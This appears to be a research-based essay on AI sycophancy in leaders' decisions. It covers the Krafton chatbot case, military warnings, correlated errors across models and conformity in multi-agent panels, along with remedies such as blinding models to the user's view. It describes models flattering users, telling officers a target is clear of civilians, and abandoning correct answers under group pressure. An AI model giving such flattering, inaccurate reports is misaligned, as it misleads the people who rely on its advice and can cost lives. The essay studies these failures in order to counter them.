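American courts often protect confidential conversations between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Sidley explains that Kim's chats had no such protection because he had not obtained the advice through a lawyer. In *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger note that the court treated the chatbot's recommendations as evidence of Krafton's intentions. They warn that deleting such records may make matters worse, and add that the law on AI and legal privilege is still developing.

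A leader with something to hide can be better off with a human yes-man than with a chatbot. He might betray her, but a spoken conversation leaves no transcript. A chatbot will not report her on its own initiative, but it produces a complete written record of what she wanted and when. That record helps courts and investigators after the damage is done. It could also deter other leaders once they know about it, though a leader who fears disclosure may switch to a system that keeps no records.

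### Leaders in government and the armed forces

Politicians and commanders have begun to use chatbots too. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used AI tools for a second opinion, including to ask whether his government should do the opposite of what it planned. In October 2025, Major General William Taylor, who led the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he was using a chatbot to help improve his decisions as a commander.

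ChatGPT records from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, show more modest use. New Scientist obtained them in early 2025 under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Their release also shows that a minister's chats, like Kim's, can become public.

Armed forces are adopting such tools for routine use. The American military's GenAI.mil suite includes Google's Gemini, according to Small Wars Journal. The Dutch army is developing its own chatbot, DefGPT, to help its personnel in wartime.

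None of these accounts describes a decision that flattery from a chatbot made worse, but that is only weak reassurance. Kim's case came to light because somebody sued, and governments keep many such conversations secret. Even a published conversation would rarely show what the leader would have decided without it.

The Krafton case is an observed harm, and the AI Incident Database records it as one in *Incident 1449*. A court established what Krafton did and what ChatGPT recommended, but it did not need to decide whether the company would have behaved differently without the chatbot. The main warnings about governments and armed forces are predictions.

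*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) considers AI systems that help officers choose targets and plan operations. Kwik predicts that sycophancy would strengthen officers' existing biases in the short term and, over a longer period, lead the organisation to trust its systems too much. He presents these predictions as theory to guide more detailed research. He also discusses remedies, from retraining the models to training their users.

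The Asser Institute, the Dutch research centre where Kwik works, gives an example in its summary of the article (2025). An officer wants to hear that a military target is clear of civilians. The system reports that it is, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

Such a fault could lead officers to trust the system too much. Suppose that 95 of 100 proposed targets are clear, and that the system always reports that the target is clear, as officers hope. It will be right 95 times. An officer who looks at its record will think it excellent, although it was wrong all five times a warning would have saved lives. The advice of Axelrod and Page's rational sycophant also looks good until the rare disaster. In war, the officer may not learn about the disaster, because nobody may be able to inspect the building afterwards.

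PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, issued a similar warning on 9 June 2026, calling AI sycophancy a "severe threat", according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). The newspaper said models would reinforce officers' prejudices, confirm choices they had already made and ignore alternatives, which could cause tactical and strategic miscalculations, heavier losses and collateral damage. It named command, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk.

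The wargaming example is especially worrying. Officers play through a plan against a simulated enemy to find out how it could fail. If the instructions to the model playing the enemy show that the officers like the plan, the model might choose moves that the plan can defeat. The exercise would then give the officers false confidence in a bad plan, and its results would look like independent evidence.

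The article's publication in PLA Daily is good evidence that the Chinese military takes the problem seriously, but not that the problem has already harmed an operation, and Liu reports no such case.

Similar predictions in the United States rely largely on experiments with civilians. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) argues that worse human judgement is the greater danger. It cites the number-puzzle experiment by Batista and Griffiths, and Wharton research that found people rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. These studies make the military predictions more plausible. But the effect on staff officers could be smaller than in the experiments, because they have training, other sources and superiors who may question the result, or larger, because they have less time and far more at stake.

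*Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* (Laperruque, 2026) extends the concern to the police. A detective who tells a model whom he suspects is in a similar position to an officer who tells it what he hopes to find at a target.

### When dissent might be sabotage

All these warnings assume that a leader would benefit from an adviser who contradicts her. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger is less sure, at least about presidents. After reading critical accounts of two recent American administrations, he pointed out that a president is often surrounded by people who want to sabotage her, for example to give another faction more power, so she has to watch for them and discourage disloyalty. She has also won a long series of contests, partly by trusting her own strengths when other people doubted her, and she learns from both experiences to discount objections.

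She can still accept new facts. Roger thinks the hard part is deciding how seriously to take dissent when the facts are not clear-cut, as with most forecasts and judgements of strategy.

The difficulty would remain even if she reasoned perfectly. Suppose she is 70% sure that a plan is good. An honest adviser objects to 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, while a saboteur objects to everything. If the chance that her adviser is a saboteur is *q*, then a good plan draws an objection with probability 0.1 × (1 − *q*) + *q*, and a bad one with probability 0.9 × (1 − *q*) + *q*. By Bayes' rule, an objection should change her confidence as follows:

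| Chance that the adviser is a saboteur (*q*) | Her confidence in the plan after an objection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 66% |

A leader who completely trusts her adviser should abandon a plan if he objects to it. If she thinks there is an even chance that he is a saboteur, she should still consider the plan more likely to be good than bad after he objects. She may then overrule an honest warning even though she is not vain and has reasoned correctly.

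Kim faced a milder form of this problem. He had some reason to discount Cleveland's warning that delaying the game would increase the risk, because Cleveland stood to gain from an early release. Kim put the executives' behaviour down to greed. But Krafton's creative director also favoured a release that year, and Park thought the game was in reasonable shape. Both worked for the company that would have to pay. A leader preoccupied with disloyalty can easily overlook such agreement between the people she suspects and people with no reason to side with them.

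Roger concludes that even very capable AI advisers might be less useful to a president than one would hope. An AI adviser is not competing for a post in the next government, which should make it easier to trust than an ambitious official. But a president might suspect its developer of political bias, or worry that somebody had tampered with it. She would then have reason to discount even its good objections, as she would with the official's.

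One reply to Roger's argument is that a leader's staff could run a reversed-view test on an AI adviser, and repeat it with rival politicians' plans instead of her own. If it objected to her rivals' plans as readily as to hers, she would have less reason to suspect it of working against her. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a model can treat all politicians alike in tests and still be wrong, or compromised, on one important subject. She would also have to want the test, and she might not, since people in Naveed and Fain's experiment trusted the more accurate chatbot less.

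Roger also raises a problem about honesty. Political staff often have to choose between truthfulness and loyalty, as when a journalist asks an official whether she believes in the policy she is defending. An AI adviser that never lied would be awkward for a president if journalists or opponents could also question it. She might prefer one that put loyalty first, but an adviser that will mislead others for her sake may not be frank with her.

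He expects sycophancy and suspicion to be worse in autocratic governments. Saddam Hussein had to kill a minister to make the others agree with him, and the story reached his officers and later the world. A ruler who disliked an AI model's frank answers could instead order a more agreeable version, and few people outside the office would need to know.

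## Whether several machine advisers give independent opinions

A chief executive who doubts her chatbot's approval of a takeover can ask four other chatbots. How much she learns from them depends on whether they make different mistakes from the first.

Suppose five advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and one adviser's mistake makes the others no more likely to err. At least three of them are then right with probability

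10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If the advisers are five copies of one model that always gives the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time. In an intermediate case, all five repeat a single answer in 60% of cases and answer independently in the rest. The majority is then right with probability

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.837 ≈ 0.75.

Copying does even more damage to the value of unanimous advice:

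| How the five advisers answer | Majority is right | All five agree | Right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 84% | 17% | 99% |
| With one shared answer in 60% of cases | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Always identically | 70% | 100% | 70% |

In the middle row, five matching answers are barely better than one. A leader who thought the advisers were independent would be almost certain.

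### Shared mistakes across companies

Advisers have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Companies train their models separately, so a leader might expect models from different companies to make largely independent errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, covering 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13%. People's wrong answers would probably also match more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched,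 even if the models came from different companies. As models become more accurate, their second opinions may therefore become less independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent advisers a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They did this for 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The formula is

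effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ),

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The two models with the most similar errors came from different companies, Anthropic and Google.

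Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes on the same questions. That comparison favours people, because a human majority defined the right answers. The low figure for the models is better supported, since the models were worth only two votes on a separate test with predetermined answers.

A vote among advisers cannot produce the right answer if none of them gives it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, perhaps because one of so many models will usually guess correctly. But a leader's questions rarely come with answer options, and when Chen removed the options, all the models failed on the same ten of 79 questions.

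In Chen's tests, combining models rarely beat using the best one alone, because weaker models could outvote it. When the models were of similar quality, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by about three percentage points on average.

The accuracy of a second model can matter more than which company made it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to explain why. If two models each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept it with probability

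*p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With a *p* of 30%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the risk from 17% to 14%. Halving *p* with ρ still at 0.36 reduces it to 7%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average ρ of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them in one of their tests, which read the models' judgements from their internal numbers. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in pairs from the same family and 8.9% in pairs from different families.

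Asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for a second opinion. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers at a time to hard science and maths questions. In one set of results for the science questions, the model gave highly consistent answers 77% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

### Similar ideas and strategies

Leaders also ask for ideas, which nobody can mark right or wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 models gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly described it as a river or a weaver.

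*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this description. It finds one dominant image and a long tail of others, and argues that answers to the same prompt will score as similar on the original measure even when their ideas differ. It leaves open whether the effect is real. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) partly avoids this objection by comparing models with people who answered the same prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.86 between answers from the same model, 0.75 between answers from different models and 0.66 between answers from different people. A leader who wants varied answers does better to ask a different model than to ask the same one again, and better still to ask another person.

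Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business dilemmas to leading models. The models mostly preferred distinctive products over standard ones, helping workers over replacing them, and long-term plans over short-term ones. Levina reports that across thousands of simulations, the models chose the same fashionable strategies almost uniformly, whatever the company's circumstances.

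Advice to follow a fashionable strategy need not be sycophantic, because the models may recommend it to everybody. But if the chief executive already likes that strategy, five models could all endorse it without any of them properly considering her company.

### Models that see each other's answers

The models discussed so far worked separately. Some designers instead let models read each other's answers and revise their own, hoping that discussion will correct mistakes.

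The usual test for conformity comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In his 1950s experiments, actors unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and the real participants went along with them about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted the method for 12 openly published models and nine kinds of question. Each model saw the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants, and the researchers counted how often it gave up its own answer for theirs.

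| What the model knew about the others | Adopted their wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.3% |
| They shared its group, "Blue" | 16.4% |
| They belonged to another group, "Green" | 4.2% |
| They had a "safety-aligned" label | 19.6% |
| Nothing, but the model reasoned before answering | 6.7% |

The models conformed less often than Asch's participants, though most of the questions were unlike his. Their answers changed with the group names, even though the names gave no information about who was right.

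One honest ally sharply cut conformity among Asch's participants, to about 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' main test, a correct ally from the majority's group made no clear difference to the models' conformity. When the majority shared the model's group and the ally did not, conformity rose to 21.4%. This increase largely disappeared when the models reasoned first. Other experiments on allies have had mixed results.

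Models also conform more readily to answers close to their own. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every leading model it tested, but very little when the others' answer was far from the model's. A group might therefore move a model's payback forecast from six years to five more easily than from six to two, and might then move it further. Ten participants often had no more influence than five.

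*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models were much more likely to abandon a right answer when a group was unanimously wrong than to abandon a wrong answer when the group was unanimously right. Conformity is therefore more harmful than it would be if models gave way mainly to correct majorities. Asking the models to reason did not reliably solve the problem, so the improvement that Soffer and colleagues found may not hold generally.

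### Consensus, mixed panels and assigned roles

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied panels of three or seven models that discussed a question before giving a verdict. Each panel read a debate about an unfamiliar scientific topic. In their instructions, the researchers gave some members a true belief about the topic and others a false one, so every panel began divided.

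In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for members of the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 54% of the time and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Voting without discussion gave 54% accuracy. Discussion did not help groups of human judges either, as they were right 63% of the time before talking and 62% afterwards.

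Mixed panels did better. This table shows how often a minority member changed its answer in panels of seven:

| Panel | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58% to 64%, while the panels of copies got slightly worse. Members of the mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from using different models.

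Mixing models does not always help. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate lowered accuracy on every version of a common-sense test, and that it could fail even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, gave debating models instructions ranging from "peacemaker", which put harmony first, to "troublemaker", which put independent judgement first. Groups of only peacemakers tended to do worst, and the best groups often combined both roles, but the gains were small. On common-sense questions, two copies of Qwen3 scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, depending on their roles, while a single copy scored 85.5%.

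### Resemblance to groupthink

A panel of models that drops a correct minority view looks much like the groups in Janis's cases, and pressure for consensus makes both worse. Similarity among members was among the best predictors of groupthink in McCauley's study of historical decisions, and copies of one model are about as similar as members can be. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that groups of models fail to pool facts known only to individual members. Flowers's groups also failed to do this under directive leaders.

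The likeness is weaker when it comes to motives. Unlike Schlesinger, who feared being thought a nuisance, a model has no membership to lose.

Models can conform to a group as if they wanted to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) distinguished this from conforming because others may know better, and found signs of both in up to five of the six models tested. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that conformity rises when a vote is public, when it will count in a performance review, or when the others are colleagues the model will keep working with.

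The models may have learned this pattern from text by and about people who did have something to lose. *In Search of Machine Normativity* favours that explanation because training models to follow instructions reduced their conformity, which suggests that they conformed before this training. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) instead attributes the conformity to preference training, which it says penalises dissent. It also found that copies of one model did better correcting their own work alone than in an unguided debate, and that conformity was only one of three causes of the worse results. Some models went wrong because the extra text disrupted their reasoning or because the method of reaching consensus failed, so a model that abandons a right answer in a group has not always conformed.

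Groupthink also requires contact between group members. The nine models in Kohli's panel had no access to each other's answers but still made the same mistakes. Isolating models prevents conformity but does not remove errors they already share.

### A leader and staff who use the same model

The chief executive's staff may all use the same assistant. Before a meeting about the takeover, five managers might each tell it that the chief executive is keen on the plan and ask for an assessment. None of the experiments described here tested this situation, so what follows is inferred from their results.

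The assistant in the earlier reversed-view test endorsed a plan in 80 of 100 runs when the asker favoured it and in 50 when the asker gave no view. If the managers use this assistant, and mentioning the chief executive's preference has the same effect as stating one's own, at least three of the five reports will endorse the takeover 94% of the time, compared with 50% if the managers don't mention her preference. The chance that all five endorse it rises from 3% to 33%. The managers have not discussed the plan, so she could easily mistake their agreement for the result of five separate checks.

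Giving each manager a different model might not help, because every prompt would still contain her preference and all the models Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned toward the user's view.

The effect could be weaker than in this example, since the managers are reporting someone else's opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of another person made little difference to a model's answers. The effect would probably be stronger if the managers adopted the plan as their own and wrote "we want to buy this company".

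A belief stated in the prompt can greatly change a model's answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, before reading any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85% of the time with no added belief and 13% of the time when its instructions contained a false one. Those instructions told the model what to believe, which is much stronger pressure than mentioning what a chief executive would like.

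Asking the managers one at a time might not help here, though it could have uncovered the private disagreement in Leana's groups. These managers may have formed their private opinions with the assistant's help, and if so, each would give the chief executive the same endorsement.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) comes closest to testing a team of this kind. In 138 groups of three, people had to combine facts held by different members to choose whom to hire. Some groups had a model for each member, some shared one model, and some had none. But the models guided the discussion without recommending a candidate, and there was no leader's preference for them to pass on. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) offers experimental evidence that crowds can judge more accurately when their members choose different decision aids, which is a reason to worry about a staff that all uses the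 same one.

A shared assistant could make the managers' views more alike even if nobody mentioned the chief executive. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot made people's choices more alike and more accurate. So each manager might judge the takeover better with the assistant's help, while the chief executive hears fewer independent opinions.

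## What protects leaders from agreeable advice

A leader can reduce flattery before anyone advises her, by not revealing what she hopes to hear. Janis recommended this in his 1972 book. He wanted leaders to:

- open the discussion without stating a preference, and stay away from some meetings
- ask every member to voice objections and doubts
- set up separate groups to work on the same question
- have members discuss the plan with trusted colleagues outside the group
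- invite outside experts and let members question them
- appoint a devil's advocate for each meeting, choosing a different person each time
- hold a last meeting for remaining doubts once the group has provisionally decided.

Of these safeguards, withholding the leader's preference has the best experimental support, because groups with directive leaders used fewer facts in several laboratory studies. The safeguards also have drawbacks. Long debates use up time in a crisis, and every outsider who hears a secret plan might leak it.

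### The Cuban missile crisis

Janis thought Kennedy had adopted much of this approach after the Bay of Pigs. In October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He consulted many of the people who had advised him on the invasion, including Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, but he ran the discussions differently. He missed some meetings so that the others would speak freely, and he brought in outside experts. At one stage the advisers split into groups, wrote up the cases for an air strike and a naval blockade, and swapped papers so that each group could attack the other's.

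On the first day nearly everyone, including Kennedy, had expected to bomb the missile sites. Within a week he chose the blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

Historians have questioned how much the procedure contributed. The early accounts relied heavily on *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir. President Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, concluded from the tapes that the memoir was unreliable. Stern thought the President had done the most to restrain a group that often favoured force.

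On 27 October most of the advisers opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, but Kennedy favoured the trade. That evening he and a few advisers agreed to offer it secretly, without telling the rest of the group. During his absences from the group he kept to his public schedule, partly to stop reporters noticing the crisis.

The debate probably helped by letting the Americans consider the blockade properly before anyone ordered an attack. But the settlement also required a president who overruled most of his advisers and a Soviet leader willing to back down, so the good outcome in this one crisis is weak evidence for the way the Americans ran their meetings.

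### Multiple advocacy

Open discussion can still favour the adviser with the largest staff or the best access to the president. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", in which officials who really disagree argue their cases before the president on fair terms. He set three conditions:

- The advocates have roughly equal information, influence, analytical help and skill in argument.
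- The president takes part and keeps an eye on how the process is working.
- The schedule leaves enough time for a real debate.

A custodian, typically the national security adviser, looks after the process. He strengthens the weaker advocates, finds someone to argue for a neglected option and seeks new sources of information. He cannot do this fairly if he is also promoting his own policy.

The Bay of Pigs discussions did not meet George's first condition. Bissell both ran the operation and estimated its chances, and Schlesinger and Fulbright had no good way to check what he said. A custodian could have asked an independent team to test the forecast of an uprising, and made the group answer Fulbright's objections. But George's system takes a great deal of a president's time, and it works only if the president wants advisers to argue.

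### Assigned and sincere dissent

When nobody objects to a plan, a leader can appoint a devil's advocate. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply sought agreement. But the groups that sought agreement were more satisfied and more eager to keep working together, which may explain why leaders neglect devil's advocacy.

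In work published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that sincere dissent stimulated more and better ideas than devil's advocates did. A devil's advocate tended to make people think of further support for the view they already held. Even an advocate whose real opinion matched the assigned role helped less than a sincere dissenter. Listeners may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know someone was told to make it.

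Assigned dissent still has some value, but in a 2002 experiment with employees and managers, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement among group members was better than a devil's advocate at preventing a one-sided search for information. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a devil's advocate may also have no real alternative in mind, may suffer for challenging powerful people, and cannot represent doubts that colleagues have never voiced.

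Leaders can also use the role of devil's advocate to make a sincere dissenter harmless. George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed the escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, who worked on Asian policy at the time, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate. They let him speak occasionally, felt they had given the other side a hearing, and kept escalating.

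### Israel's review department

Israel made dissent a permanent job after its intelligence failure in 1973. Its military intelligence service had judged an Egyptian and Syrian attack unlikely almost until it began. Analysts believed Egypt would not fight until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and they explained away troop movements that did not fit this belief. After the war, the service created a small review department known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely".

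In 2007, Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, described how the department's experienced officers criticised the division's papers, wrote papers arguing for different conclusions, and studied dangers that others thought improbable. They sent their memos directly to the head of military intelligence and to major decision-makers, so a mindguard in the research division could not suppress the memos.

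The department did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli news organisations later reported that its head had warned of a possible confrontation in the weeks before, contrary to the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred. Sincere dissent also failed. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas attack plan more than a year earlier, and that an analyst warned in July 2023 that Hamas had rehearsed something very similar, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

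If these reports are right, the department could warn senior officers but could not make them act. Its role may also have weakened its warnings, because readers who expect an office to disagree can treat each objection as routine. The department may still have been useful despite one disaster, since a mistaken forecast that it corrected in time would probably never become news.

### Judging the reasoning and asking for the worst case

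Advisers whose job is to object have to persuade leaders by their reasoning. Axelrod and Page think leaders should judge all advice by its reasoning, and warn that a success can hide a dangerous risk. According to the Ford School of Public Policy, they recommend that leaders stop rewarding and punishing advisers for outcomes and instead assess the depth and coherence of their advice.

They also recommend formal procedures that make advisers consider worst cases, and a culture that encourages honesty. In the earlier example, a rational sycophant backed an action that gained 1 nine times out of ten and lost 20 the rest of the time. Suppose the leader requires him to write down the worst plausible loss and its probability. If he answers honestly, anyone can see that the expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 is larger than the expected gain of 0.9. To make the action look worthwhile, he would have to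 put the probability of the loss below about 4.8%, and a colleague could compare that figure with how often such losses occurred in similar cases.

Axelrod and Page accept that leaders will find it hard not to reward advice that turned out well. Judging advice by its coherence is also risky, because a courtier may argue better than an honest expert. This safeguard is particularly weak with a language model, which can argue coherently for either side of most questions. A reversed-view test gives better evidence of whether the chatbot would have argued the opposite for a different leader.

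### Training models to resist agreement

Preference training can amplify a small bias toward agreement, so developers can try to correct it at that stage. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues derive a version of the model that is as close as possible to the one ordinary preference training would produce, but no more sycophantic than the model was before that training. The method does not remove sycophancy that the model already had, and it requires the developer to recognise sycophantic answers.

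A developer can also train a model on examples in which it keeps a correct answer when a user pushes back, but the model may then also stop responding to good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested for this problem in four small open models. They challenged a model's first answer without evidence when it was right, and supplied a reference note supporting the correct answer when it was wrong.

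On fact-checking questions, training a Llama model to resist unsupported challenges made it abandon correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but also made it 54 points less likely to correct a mistake when shown the evidence. In three of the four models, this training reduced yielding to unsupported challenges in all twelve tests but made the models worse at using evidence in nine. It did not reduce yielding in the fourth model, which was already fairly resistant.

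Ma and colleagues got better results by training on both skills together. The Llama model then gave in 26 points less often on the same questions, and its use of evidence did not decline. But the two skills failed to improve together in seven of the 16 tests across the four models. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports somewhat encouraging results from a method that trains a model's reasoning. An older Qwen model trained this way resisted sycophancy but still accepted 79.6% of users' tentative, correct suggestions.

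More recent commercial models show a similar trade-off. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed an answer to match a suggestion, which was right for half of the questions and wrong for the other half:

| Who made the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 adopted it | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A source described as reliable | 27% | 98% |

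Instructions not to defer to the user also reduced the influence of reliable sources. With such instructions, Opus 5 would be harder for a chief executive to sway, but it might also ignore her auditor. In open models, disabling a tiny set of the internal weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections. Sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable corrections seem to share some internal mechanisms, which makes it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

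Training can also reduce sycophancy only for the wording that developers test. Many newer models in Parikh's study agreed less when a user added the tag "right?", and they reacted much the same way to "correct?". But of the 17 models that clearly resisted the tag in his July tests, 15 agreed at least as often as normal when the user wrote "I'm leaning toward" an option. Parikh suggests changing the wording of sycophancy tests with each new release, because a model that passes a fixed test may still be sycophantic when users phrase things differently.

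### Published rules for models

Public rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec are the nearest equivalent to the British code for civil servants. The people who train a model can use them as a goal, and outsiders can judge the model against them, but the rules do not ensure that it will comply. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before it released the flattering GPT-4o update.

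The effect of a rule is hard to measure separately from the training that accompanies it. A rule against endorsing false claims may not reduce excessive praise.

### Neutral questions and hidden opinions

A leader who asks "Will this purchase pay for itself within three years?" instead of announcing that it will is following Janis's advice to withhold a preference. Software can do the rewording for her. Dubois and colleagues compared several treatments of users' statements, using a statistical scale on which lower scores mean less sycophancy:

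| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The same model turns the statement into a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrites it and passes on only the question | −0.55 |

The best method was to hide the original statement from the model that gave the advice. The test does not show that leaders would make better decisions. Even a neutral question can come with a false assumption, such as an inflated sales forecast in the attached business plan.

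Telling a model to disregard the user's opinion is less effective than removing that opinion from the prompt. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two older models 60 disputes. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts, and the researchers varied only which account was the user's and which came first. GPT-4.1's average bias would lead it to side with the user about 99% of the time in an evenly balanced dispute. When they told it not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected, and the equivalent figure fell to about 5%.

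Christian and Mazor then greatly reduced the bias by showing each model the verdict of a copy that did not know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 79% of the time, but more often when the verdict favoured the user than when it did not. A leader who wants the full benefit should therefore read the copy's answer directly, before a model that knows her position can revise it.

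Anonymity often makes human advisers franker, since a leader cannot punish a critic she cannot identify. Telling a model that the leader won't see its answer seems to have little effect. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would, and the user's false belief influenced the answers by about the same amount in both cases. It matters more that the model doesn't know the leader's opinion.

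Leaders find it harder to hide their opinions from an AI adviser that stores past conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems can lead a model into error or help it correct one, depending on whether the stored information is accurate. Sycophancy fell sharply when the stored conversation included the user admitting a mistake. Deleting the whole memory could therefore remove useful corrections along with the leader's opinions.

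A leader who cannot hide her view can ask the model to consider how it would answer someone who believed the opposite. Charles Lord and colleagues found in 1984 that a similar exercise reduced people's bias more than telling them to be fair. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) used worked examples to teach six models to consider the opposite view in this way. They measured how much more often a model chose an answer when the user favoured it than when the user opposed it. For Claude Opus 4.6, with users who sounded certain, this ratio fell from about 25 to almost 1. A ratio of 1 would mean the user's view had no effect.

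A general instruction not to be sycophantic had mixed results in the same study, and increased the bias in some models. The worked examples also failed with Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users and did so slightly more when given the examples. It then answered yes less than half as often to a user who was certain of yes as to one who was certain of no, so its answers still depended on the user's opinion.

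### Models as devil's advocates

Leaders can also have a model argue against a plan in a meeting. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), by two staff members of an American army college, proposes an AI "Chief Skeptic" for national security leaders. It would make them compare rival explanations of the evidence and replace vague assurances with probabilities. In 1961, it might have asked the Joint Chiefs what they meant by "a fair chance". The article reports no test of the idea, but researchers have tried related systems on groups of volunteers.

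In the hiring experiment in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, a model watched each group's chat and intervened when it judged that a message would help. If members agreed too quickly, it argued for another candidate. It could also summarise the discussion or prompt a quiet member to speak. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a model, compared with 32.6% of those without one, even though the model had not been told who the best candidate was.

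The experiment did not test the devil's advocate messages separately, so the summaries and prompts may account for much of the gain. The volunteers were also strangers with no boss present. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), an earlier study of 281 groups, found that a model acting as facilitator led members to share more information, but neither the model nor a human facilitator significantly improved their decisions.

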